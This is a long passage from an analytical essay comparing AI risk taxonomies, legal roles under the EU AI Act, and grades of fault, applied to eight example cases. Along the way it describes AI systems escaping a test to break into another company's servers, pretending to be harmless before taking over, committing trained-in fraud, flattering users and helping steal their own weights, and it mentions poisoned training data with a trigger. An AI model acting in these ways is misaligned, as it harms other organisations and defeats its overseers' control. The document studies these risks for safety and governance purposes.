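The schemes so far assume a system that more or less does something useful and then goes wrong. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that many products never worked, and that debates about AI ethics overlook this. They selected 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, from a journalists' database of over 800. In each, a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. They tagged the cases repeatedly and merged the tags into four classes.

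Some tasks are impossible, such as detecting criminality from a person's face, because the data has no plausible connection to what is being predicted. Engineering failures are bad choices during development. Google's Nest smoke and carbon monoxide detector let people silence it with a wave of the hand, and the company recalled it after finding that other movements could switch it off. Post-deployment failures appear once people use the system. For example, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their face recognition searches in one year. Communication failures are false or misleading claims about what a product can do. One accounting start-up, for example, claimed to use AI but relied largely on a team of accountants.

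In one of their cases, a British government contractor used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests taken by foreign students. It classified 97% of the 58,459 tests as suspicious and 58% as invalid. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but started cancelling visas anyway. Estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Someone could reasonably have objected to the system on grounds of privacy or fairness, but a simpler question was whether it could distinguish cheats from honest students.

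Raji and colleagues find the same gap in audits of hiring software. Auditors check whether each protected group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate, but rarely check whether the software predicts job performance. A program that ranked applicants at random would tend to pass this audit. Raji and colleagues also argue that focusing on whether a product works makes the law easier to use, since consumer protection, warranty and product liability law already deal with goods that don't work.

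The argument has been influential. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces the four classes under the heading "risks from malfunctions". But the 283 cases are not evidence that malfunction is more common or more harmful than other causes, because Raji and colleagues deliberately excluded cases in which the technology had not failed. Their communication class also stretches the idea of a technical failure. Police who used Amazon's face recognition software at its 80% confidence setting, although Amazon later recommended 95% or 99%, had the same software as police who changed the setting, and the difference lay in the sales material and the manual.

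### Systems that work as built

The eight cases can now be coded by technical failure and by the atlas's categories.

| Case | Technical failure | IBM category |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring bias | Wrong objective or too little data, depending on what the model learned to predict | Training data and output |
| Voice fraud | None | Output |
| Chatbot dependence | Wrong objective, if training rewarded long conversations | Output |
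| Trading crash | Interaction between agents that may each work as designed | Agentic |
| Test escape | Wrong objective or wrong goal, plus weak containment | Agentic |
| Job loss | None | Non-technical |
| Poisoned data | Corrupted training data | Training data |
| Water use | None | Non-technical |

Several of these codes depend on facts that only an investigation could establish. The companion chatbot, for example, may have had a sensible objective but been poor at recognising distress. The code for the trading crash depends on what counts as the system, because each firm could test its own agent and find no fault while the market as a whole failed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues more generally that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole.

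Voice fraud, job loss and water use involve no technical failure. Voice fraud needs a convincing clone, firms automate entry-level jobs because the software can do them, and data centres use water to cool their machines as designed. Harms from working systems are the main reply to Raji and colleagues, who in 2022 called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature" and pointed out that a system has to work before it can work too well. Many systems now work, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 were dangerous because they were capable.

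Shah and colleagues go further and judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already works well against mistakes. They reserve "severe" for harm to humanity as a whole. By that definition, the harm was not severe when Michigan's unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, one of whom had to file for bankruptcy. Their judgement is therefore compatible with Raji and colleagues' claim that regulators should give malfunctions far more attention.

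Some writers keep every harm on this axis by broadening the meaning of failure. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, begin with a standard engineering definition, the inability of a system to perform its expected function. They then classify Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre as a failure because many Western observers would consider its effect harmful, though they acknowledge that this is exactly the effect intended. Used this way, "failure" means no more than "harm", and an engineer can no longer tell from the label whether there is anything to repair.

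A data centre's water use resembles the broken vase in that someone pursued a goal and ignored the harm to everything else, but the two cases differ in what the designer wanted. The robot's designer would consider the broken vase a mistake and change the robot's objective. The data centre's owner may see the water bill and still find nothing wrong with the system, so a change will probably have to come from the water company or the planning authority.

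## Who causes the risk and who must answer for it

A taxonomy of technical failures can show an engineer which part to repair, but not whose job it is to repair it. That depends on whose action caused the harm, who could have prevented it, and who is legally accountable for it, three questions that people often confuse.

In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort risks partly by who is acting, and use this driver as their example of human error. They believe that knowing who acted shows where to aim prevention. But they conclude that the car needed to get better at recognising pedestrians, which is a job for programmers rather than the driver. Prosecutors decided that Uber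 was not criminally liable and charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### Eight pathways

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts risks by how and when a system becomes dangerous, in a table with two rows for timing and four columns for cause. The examples below are his.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
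| Before deployment | A saboteur trains the system on unsafe data | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | Astronomers extract a ready-made AI from a signal from space | The system improves itself and develops its own goals |
| After deployment | A hacker flips a sign, so a system meant to cure cancer tries to cause it | The system misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the bit that keeps the system friendly | The system pretends to be harmless for years, then takes over |

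Yampolskiy thinks the environmental causes are unlikely and worries most about deliberate design, because a malicious designer can build in any of the other flaws. He acknowledges that most problems fit several cells and says he put each where it was most likely to occur.

Much of this overlap arises because the columns mix intent with cause. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe whether somebody meant the harm, while "environment" and "independently" describe what produced it. A system that pretends to be harmless for years acts both independently and on purpose, but the table allows only one of these answers.

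Slattery and colleagues started their taxonomy of causes from Yampolskiy's table. They first split his "cause" into cause (internal or external to the AI) and intent. Their coders still found "cause" too broad, because it seemed to include intent and timing. The coders had mostly been recording who acted, so the team renamed the axis "actor". An outside expert then objected that this confused AI agents with AI tools, since a gun used to kill someone is not an actor, and the team settled on "entity".

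The split lets a risk have AI as its entity and also be intentional, a combination that Yampolskiy's columns could not record. When the team first converted his table, it classified both "independently" cells as unintentional. In the finished scheme, 51% of the risks in the subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals have this combination.

### Human, AI or other

In the finished scheme, the entity is "human" if people's decisions or actions cause the risk, and "AI" if an AI system's decisions or actions do. "Other" covers risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI, and risks whose source is ambiguous or unspecified. The shares are 38% human, 42% AI and 20% other.

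These shares show how people write about AI risks, and are weak evidence of what causes them. The coders recorded the entity that each document *presented* as the main cause. The team's notes list choosing poor training data as a human cause, yet the coders attributed 71% of the risks in the unfair discrimination subdomain to AI and only 13% to humans. They would probably label the hiring bias case AI if a document said "the model ranks some applicants lower", and human if it said "the firm chose skewed data". They also attributed 46% of environmental risks to AI and 29% to humans, though people decide where to build data centres and how to cool them.

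Writers seem more likely to name people as the cause of a risk when those people mean harm. They attribute 81% of fraud and scam risks to humans. For false or misleading information, they attribute only 4% of risks to humans and 87% to AI.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to humans through training requirements and those attributed to AI through technical standards. This doesn't follow from the data, because whether a document makes a person or an AI the grammatical subject is a poor guide to the remedy. If a firm chose skewed data, the remedy may be to train its staff, even if the document blamed the model. The team acknowledges that many "AI risks" require people to intervene during design or governance, and that dividing causes into human and AI simplifies how the two interact.

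### The accountability tree

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell sort harms to whole societies by accountability. They ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the AI's creators, and the first "no" determines the type of harm.

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
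| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Are they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation |

If every answer is yes, the case is state weaponisation, the sixth type.

*TASRA* illustrates several types of risk with stories. In the "bigger than expected" story, a chatbot advises people to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. It does well in a trial, but then half of all young adults start using it, and groups of friends leave their jobs or colleges together. In the "worse than expected" story, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, and millions of people gradually become distrustful. In the "wilful indifference"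 story, employees warn that a company's product is harming its users, but the company never finds a convenient time to change its profitable strategy.

The types of risk call for different remedies, so the tree meets Critch and Russell's own test of usefulness. They suggest systems that predict and limit their own impact for unexpectedly large effects, and audits for indifference. Where responsibility is diffuse, they want institutions that monitor interactions among many companies' systems, because any one company may be unable to notice the danger.

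Critch and Russell's example of diffuse responsibility is the 2010 flash crash. No unified group had created the trading algorithms whose interaction caused it, so the first question is enough to classify it. They object that Yampolskiy's taxonomy assumes a system's creators share a single intention, which may not be true when different people build several systems for different ends. This criticism is fair for his "on purpose" and "by mistake" columns. But Yampolskiy also mentions groups of AIs that are dangerous together although each is safe alone. He puts them under "independently", which attributes the danger to the machines, whereas Critch and Russell attribute it to the lack of anyone accountable.

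Individuals can still be answerable for a diffuse event. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, over large orders he had placed and then cancelled, which they said had contributed to the flash crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. The tree has no place for him because its questions are about the technology's creators.

### Is the tree exhaustive?

Critch and Russell call the tree exhaustive. They borrow the method from fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every possible failure. If every question has a yes-or-no answer, every case the tree covers falls into one of the six types. But the tree covers only harm on the scale of a society, so a single case of voice fraud has no type.

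Some of the questions also lack a clear answer. Suppose a company's engineers expect its product to do serious damage and its directors do not. The risk is classed as wilful indifference if the engineers' view counts as the creators' expectation, and as "worse than expected" if the directors' view does.

Focusing on creators causes problems when someone else misuses their work. Under criminal weaponisation, Critch and Russell discuss delivery-drone software that someone alters so that the drones carry explosives. The software's creators wanted to deliver parcels, so their answers to the tree's questions could never lead to criminal weaponisation. The drone would fit better under "bigger than expected", which the tree describes as including the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. We could count the criminal as a creator, but the classification would then leave out the drone company,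 which might have been able to prevent the attack.

The order of the questions matters too. Suppose a thief writes an AI program to rob one bank, expecting no wider effect, but the program spreads and shuts down hospitals in several countries. Because the thief did not expect a major impact on society, the case counts as "bigger than expected", like the chatbot that gave bad advice, and the question about intent to harm never comes up.

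Critch and Russell describe diffusion of responsibility as a hedge in case their other five types are not exhaustive, so it is partly a category for leftovers. It would include both a group of firms that all foresaw a disaster and a group that had no idea, because the classification does not divide this type by what the firms expected. The classification gives every societal harm a place, but two careful coders could easily choose different places for the same harm.

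### Legal roles

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role, and most of the roles exist before anything goes wrong. *Article 3*, which the European Commission publishes online, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products.

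Suppose a laboratory sells a language model, a software company builds a recruitment program on it, and a supermarket uses the program to rank applicants. The laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software company is the provider of an AI system, and the supermarket is its deployer. These roles stay the same whichever of them causes any bias in the ranking.

A business can also become the provider of a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*, if it puts its own brand on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The supermarket could become a provider this way if it used an ordinary office assistant to rank applicants. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the original company would then no longer count as the provider of that system,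 but it would still have to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the supermarket access for testing. The original company would not have these duties if it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

The law still has gaps. A business that trains a general-purpose model further does not always become the provider of the modified model. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, neither the Act nor the accompanying guidelines specify who must ensure that the changes comply if they do not create a new model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026 on how to divide responsibilities between suppliers and users. The high-risk rules for employment apply only from December 2027, as the National Law Review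 reports, so the supermarket does not yet have those duties.

A new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent sets different tests for deployers and providers. It starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for this, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider may therefore have complied if a deployer gets round good safeguards, but may be in breach if there are none, even if it didn't want anyone to make such images. Classifying risks by entity would not record the difference between the two parties, because both would be labelled "human".

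### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the blamed person similarly protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and pilots who were used to relying on automation suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves.

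The Uber driver similarly had to watch a car that mostly drove itself and take over within seconds if it failed. People are bad at paying attention to a machine that rarely needs them, and Uber chose to rely on one person doing so. The driver still bears some blame, since anyone paid to watch the road ought to watch it. Turchin and Denkenberger say that such accidents typically combine failures at many levels, from weak regulation and short-sighted management to errors by programmers and operators. Someone classifying the accident who may name only one human cause will probably choose the operator, who was closest to the harm.

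Legal requirements for human oversight could create more jobs in which people answer for an AI system's decisions without being able to check them properly. Suppose a recruiter has to approve 480 of a hiring model's rankings in an eight-hour day, or one a minute. If the rankings turn out to be biased, the firm can show that a human approved each one. The recruiter had the authority to reject a ranking but not enough time to check whether it was fair.

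### The eight cases

The table below classifies the eight cases by causal entity (the human or AI system whose action produces the harm) and by responsible party (whoever should prevent the harm or answer for it). The choice of responsible party is a judgement about what people could reasonably expect, and a court might disagree.

| Case | Causal entity | Responsible party | Do the answers match? |
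|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring bias | AI: the model ranks the applicants | The firm that trained the model and any employer using it | No |
| Voice fraud | Human: the criminal | The criminal, and the cloning service if it ignored obvious abuse | Partly |
| Chatbot dependence | Other: the chatbot and the user interact | The company that runs the chatbot | No |
| Trading crash | AI: several firms' agents | Each firm for its own agent, and the market regulator for the whole | No |
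| Test escape | AI: the model under test | The developer running the test | No |
| Job loss | Human: managers at many firms | Nobody for the total, though people may expect the government to help | No |
| Poisoned data | Human: whoever planted the file and whoever uses the trigger | Both of them, and the developer that failed to check its data | Partly |
| Water use | Human: the data centre's owner | The owner, and the authority that allocates water | Partly |

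When the causal entity is AI, it can't also be the one that must answer for the risk, because every role in the Act belongs to a person or an organisation. The cause and the responsible party can also differ when people cause the harm, as with job loss. Each manager is responsible for the jobs at one firm, but none of them decided how many jobs would disappear across the economy.

The label "caused by AI" leaves out the choices that developers made. In the test escape, the model broke into another company's systems, but people chose its training, designed the barriers around the test and decided what the test machine could connect to. The label is still useful to an investigator because it shows that no person carried out the harmful step. Monitoring the model might therefore have caught it, but watching the staff more closely would not have.

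The label "caused by the developer" leaves out the incentives behind the developer's choices. In another story in *TASRA*, companies that insist on keeping humans in charge cannot match the prices of their automated rivals, and most either automate or close. Replacing one reckless manager would change little in such a market.

Turchin and Denkenberger describe a similar problem with "rational" people (the quotation marks are theirs) who accept a small chance of disaster for profit and forget how many others are taking the same risk. If each of fifty firms runs an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A coder who classified the disaster by looking only at the firm that had the accident would record a developer's bad decision. Fining that firm would reduce the danger only if it changed what the other forty-nine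 did.

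## Intended, unintended and neither

Yampolskiy's table and the accountability tree both depend partly on whether anyone intended the harm. Many taxonomies treat intent as a separate axis because attackers, unlike malfunctions, adapt to safeguards.

Suppose a chatbot's safeguards against fraud miss one phrasing in 10,000. A user who accidentally makes one forbidden request has a 0.01% chance of getting an answer. A criminal who tries 10,000 unrelated phrasings has a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse or sell it. A random sample of ordinary conversations would give the company a good estimate of the 0.01% rate but would greatly understate the criminal's chance of success.

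Shah and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary safety engineering against mistakes, but against attackers they want a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to have advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, that make up for a real attacker's greater effort. They also think that defences strong enough for an attacker should stop mistakes too. The reverse isn't true, since a latch that keeps the wind from opening a door won't keep out a burglar. Punishment also works only on those who can weigh it up, so the threat of prison may put off a voice fraudster but can't prevent a sensor fault.

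### Misuse, accidents and steep slopes

By 2019, writers on AI policy usually divided risks into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes misuse as the unethical use of AI, most clearly by someone with malicious motives, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. People worried about misuse discussed reviewing research before publication to keep dangerous methods away from criminals, while those worried about accidents tried to make systems more robust and easier to interpret.

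Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both approaches focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. Their example of an earlier cause is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and to mobilise completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this contributed to the outbreak and scale of a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Nobody had misused the trains, which ran as their operators intended.

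They use the term "structural perspective" for a focus on such causes. In a case of misuse or accident, changing one criminal's motives or making one engineer more cautious could greatly reduce the chance of harm. In a structural case, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk much the same, because the situation pushes other people towards the same act. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

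AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. If AI helped one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and might strike first in a crisis.

Existing incentives can also make AI systems more dangerous, as in the Uber crash in Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision, and Turchin and Denkenberger's remedy, better pedestrian recognition, fits that account. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the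 self-driving unit.

This example fits the counterfactual awkwardly, because one engineer who insisted on keeping the brake might have saved the pedestrian's life. The structural claim has to be about the whole industry, where another engineer or company under the same pressure would have made a similar trade-off and hurt somebody else. That is plausible, but establishing it would take evidence of how other companies behaved under similar pressure, which a single crash can't provide.

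### Is a careless disaster an accident?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, asks writers to stop using the pair without caveats. The post is about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning threats to humanity's survival. Krueger expects companies to deploy dangerous systems negligently and ignore the harm to everyone else. Krueger argues that calling the resulting disaster an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. The word "misuse" suggests that someone intended the disaster, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks the people responsible are more likely to be somewhat selfish and to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

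Several researchers replied in the comments that "accident" does not imply that no one is to blame. John Wentworth associated the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which he took to be its usual meaning in engineering. Rohin Shah, first author of the later Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Steven Byrnes mentioned the US presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had "accident" in its name and assigned a lot of blame.

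Byrnes also thought the distinction between accident and misuse was useful for newcomers. Many assume that anyone who talks about AI killing everybody means that some person wants it to, so writers need a short way to say that the people who switched the system on did not want this. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident, and that the main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only options. Byrnes agreed that there are other options, and gave the example of a war in which two countries each use AI to win and humanity dies in the crossfire. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse, because each AI was doing what its generals wanted and neither side was necessarily acting maliciously.

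People use "accident" in too many ways for anyone to win the argument about the word. One commenter noted that people in road safety now avoid it because it sounds like an excuse. But Shah's point should worry those who hope "structural" will be a tougher label, since a careless company would probably be happy to see competition blamed instead.

### How much is "mostly"?

Krueger thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommends a forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, as a primer. However, that post, on which Jess Whittlestone collaborated, argues that it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. It treats structure mainly as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a category of risks. For example, it describes the Uber crash both as an accident and as a risk with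 structural causes. The post recommends asking how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

In a later comment, the post's author wrote that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a mixture. One could sort risks by which of the three was mostly to blame, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

Suppose we measure each cause by the share of the harm that would disappear without it. If Uber's engineers would have left the brake on without the commercial pressure, the pressure accounts for 100% of the harm. If they would have resisted the pressure with better judgement, their poor judgement also accounts for 100%. So does the driver's inattention, if an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The three shares add up to 300%, and none is larger than the others.

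### Four drivers of risk

Shah and colleagues nevertheless make structural risks one of the four areas in their scheme, and name the main driver of risk in each area.

| Area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system cause harm against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
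| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and similar pressures |

The paper groups risks into these areas so that similar mitigations apply within each one. The choice of defence depends more on which actor, if any, has bad intent than on whether the subject is hacking or biology. To prevent misuse, a developer can keep criminals away from dangerous capabilities by vetting users and monitoring requests. Structural risks often each need their own solution, and many need new norms or institutions that no developer can supply, so the paper does not address them.

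The paper says its areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and leave out some risks. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Shah and colleagues would treat this as both misuse and misalignment, and use defences against both.

Because of the phrase "against the developer's intent", the four areas leave out harmful products that work as their makers intended. Suppose a company sells an app for making nude images of people without their consent. The app does what both the user and the developer want, so its harm is neither misuse nor misalignment in the paper's sense. The harm isn't a mistake, and it isn't structural either, because the company could prevent it by withdrawing the app. The omission makes sense in advice for developers who want to avoid harm, but a regulator who borrowed the four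 areas would have nowhere to put such a product.

"The AI is an adversary" also describes some misalignment poorly. One of the paper's examples is a lending system that rejects too many applicants from minority groups because part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's group. Hiring bias would therefore fall in the same category as systems that deceive their overseers. An overseer who knew why the model produced each output would notice either problem, but a firm would waste money by guarding its hiring model as if it might try to escape.

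### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three classes, and only one depends on intent. Malicious use covers deliberate harm. Malfunctions are failures and unexpected behaviour, including unreliable products and loss of control. Shah and colleagues would mostly divide these between mistakes and misalignment. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy.

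"Systemic" here refers to how widely people use AI, whereas "structural" in the DeepMind paper refers to the absence of a single agent at fault. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model. A single company's model could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act without being widely used.

| Case | Google DeepMind's areas | International report's classes |
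|---|---|---|
| Hiring bias | Misalignment | None: outside the 2026 scope |
| Voice fraud | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Chatbot dependence | Misalignment or structural | Malicious use and systemic |
| Trading crash | Structural | Malfunction or systemic |
| Test escape | Misalignment | Malfunction |
| Job loss | Structural | Systemic |
| Poisoned data | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Water use | None fits well | None: outside the 2026 scope |

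The international report has no class for two cases because its 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also discussed bias and the environment. Water use fits the DeepMind areas badly because there is no adversary, the harm doesn't come from the system's outputs, and one owner could prevent it by cooling the machines differently.

Chatbot dependence is hard to classify in both schemes. Shah and colleagues list companions that distract people from real relationships under structural risks, but they count sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, as misalignment. The international report discusses dependence under malicious use, in its section on manipulation, though it acknowledges that dependence arises unintentionally. It covers companion apps again under systemic risks. Neither heading describes a company that wanted long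 conversations and made users dependent without intending to.

Schemes that sort risks by something other than intent still tend to include a category based on it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts risks by their impacts into five areas, including "Critical System Risks" and "Misuse and Criminal Risks". Misuse is a way of causing an impact, so a criminal's use of AI to shut down a hospital's computers would seem to belong in both.

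### Grades of fault

Criminal lawyers have long dealt with harm that somebody foresaw but didn't want. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested borrowing their grades of fault, which American lawyers usually call purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. People act with purpose if they want the harm, and with knowledge if they know it will follow as a side effect. They are reckless if they know there is a chance of harm and go ahead without good reason, and negligent if they don't know of the chance but should. The commenter keeps "accident" for harm that people couldn't have been expected to foresee, which would answer much of Krueger's objection.

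| Case | Whose state of mind | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring bias | The firm that trained the model | Negligence, or recklessness if its own tests revealed the bias |
| Voice fraud | The criminal | Purpose |
| Chatbot dependence | The company that runs the chatbot | Recklessness if it knew of the danger, otherwise negligence |
| Trading crash | Each firm | Negligence or accident |
| Test escape | The developer | Negligence, or recklessness if it knew the barriers were weak |
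| Job loss | Managers at each firm | Knowledge for their own firm's jobs, with no clear grade for the total |
| Poisoned data | Whoever planted the file | Purpose |
| Water use | The data centre's owner | Knowledge |

If the only categories are misuse and accident, voice fraud and poisoned data are misuse and the other six cases are accidents. The grades divide those six. The owner of the data centre, for example, wants cool machines and gains nothing from a water shortage, but has read the forecasts and knows how much water the building will use. More testing would not help, because the owner already knows the likely effect, but a price or a limit on water might change the owner's decision.

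The grade for chatbot dependence depends on what the developer knew at the time. An early maker of companion apps might not have known that rewarding long conversations could harm people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites multiple studies which found that products optimised for engagement can foster psychological dependence. A company that reads these studies and carries on as before is probably reckless.

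When a business has many users, recklessness can also be hard to distinguish from knowingly causing harm. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. For any one user the chance of harm is remote, which sounds like recklessness at worst. But a company with ten million users should expect about a hundred victims a year, so it can be practically certain that some users will be harmed, although it can't say which ones.

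One case may also need several grades of intent. If a fraudster uses a voice-cloning service that never considered fraud, the fraudster acts with purpose and the service is negligent, so recording only the fraudster's intent would leave out the service's failure. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) cites the draft EU AI Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the provider should prepare for.

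The disadvantage is that reporters seldom know what a company knew. Internal documents may emerge years later in a lawsuit, or never, so a coder working from news stories would have to mark many grades as unknown. Rob Bensinger raised a different problem when another commenter on Krueger's post proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness". He said researchers who don't feel reckless in their daily work may conclude that the risk has nothing to do with them.

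### What an AI can intend

The legal grades apply to people and organisations, but Slattery and colleagues needed a definition of intent that could also cover AI systems. They call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. A coder can apply this definition without deciding whether an AI system is conscious or has feelings.

The database classifies 35% of its risks as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as "other". The last group includes risks that could be either, such as an AI system infringing people's privacy, and risks whose source did not make the intent clear. The group therefore largely reflects vague writing in the sources rather than a third kind of intent.

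Risks caused by people are more often described as intentional than risks caused by AI. About 23% of all the risks have a human cause and involve intent, while 9% have a human cause without intent. For AI, the figures are roughly 8% and 20%. Like the figures for causal entity, these describe how authors present risks.

Strain on the water supply is an expected outcome of cooling a data centre's machines, even if nobody wants it, so on a literal reading of the definition it is intentional. Shah and colleagues reserve "misuse" for people who use a system to cause harm, which the data centre's owner is not doing. Two careful coders could therefore give water use opposite labels, and adding their totals together would be meaningless.

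The definition also leaves open whose goal matters. One of Slattery and colleagues' examples of an intentional risk is an AI system that someone programs to deceive, where the goal may belong entirely to the programmer. In the test escape, the model and its developer have different goals. If the records show that the model needed a password to finish its task and entered the other company's systems to get it, the break-in was an expected outcome of the model's goal and an unexpected outcome of the developer's. An investigator could check whether the model broke in to get the password by running the test again with the password supplied. If the model then stayed inside the test, that was probably the reason, and if it broke out anyway, the investigator would need another explanation.

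Shah and colleagues instead say that an AI "knows" about a cause of harm if the cause is present in the model or its training, even if the model can't put it into words. Researchers might detect such knowledge by training a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. Suppose an AI makes a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. If nobody told it about the funeral, the cause of the harm was outside the system and the joke was a mistake.

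Their example of an AI trader shows how much this notion of knowledge differs from the legal one. During training, the system gains reward for making money and loses reward when caught trading on inside information. It may come to believe sincerely that its trades are legitimate, or even forget the fraud. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a person with such beliefs acted knowingly, but Shah and colleagues still class the system as misaligned because the training rewarded fraud that nobody caught.

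## When the risk arises: from data collection to decommissioning

Investigators can often find out when something happened, even if they never learn what a company knew. The simplest way to classify risks by timing is to divide them into those that arise before deployment and those that arise after it. Yampolskiy's table uses both categories without defining deployment, so when Slattery and colleagues adopted them, they defined it as use by end users.

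In Slattery and colleagues' database, 13% of the risks are classed as arising before deployment and 62% after it. The other 25% span both periods or have no clear time. The use of electricity and cooling water belongs in this group, because both training and running a model consume them. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to the period after deployment may lead people to overlook threats from development itself. They add that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which their database does not record.

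The AI Incident Database uses the same axis for real events. An automatic classifier placed 958 incidents (97%) after deployment, 22 before it and 8 under "other". A higher figure is unsurprising, because a system that only its developer uses has fewer chances to harm anyone, and reporters are less likely to hear about any harm it causes. But part of the difference may come from how coders choose the date. Slattery and colleagues give a vulnerability caused by a programming error as an example of a risk before deployment, which dates the risk by its cause. A news story about the same vulnerability would probably describe the day someone exploited it, and a coder working from that story would choose "after deployment".

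### Three dates under one label

A harm has at least three dates: when its cause enters the system, when the harm occurs, and when somebody notices it. Suppose, in the poisoned data case, that someone plants the file in March, and the developer collects it in April and releases the model in September. A thief first uses the trigger the following February, and in August an investigator traces the losses to the model.

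Different people can act in the gaps between these dates. From April to September, only the developer can find the file or the trigger. From September to February, the firms using the model can still stop it from moving money. After February, the thief can rob more customers each month that the problem goes undiagnosed. The developer can tell where to look from the label "before deployment", but a bank's fraud team would not learn from it that the theft came five months after release.

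In the hiring bias case, the harm recurs whenever the model ranks someone unfairly. If the model learned from managers' past ratings, the cause may be older than the project. Each applicant sees only a rejection, so somebody has to compare the results for different groups to notice the pattern. Suppose the model unfairly keeps 60 people a month off shortlists. If the firm makes the comparison after three months, 180 people have lost a chance of a job. After fourteen months, 840 have. The cause and the start of the harm are the same either way, so a two-way label can't record the difference.

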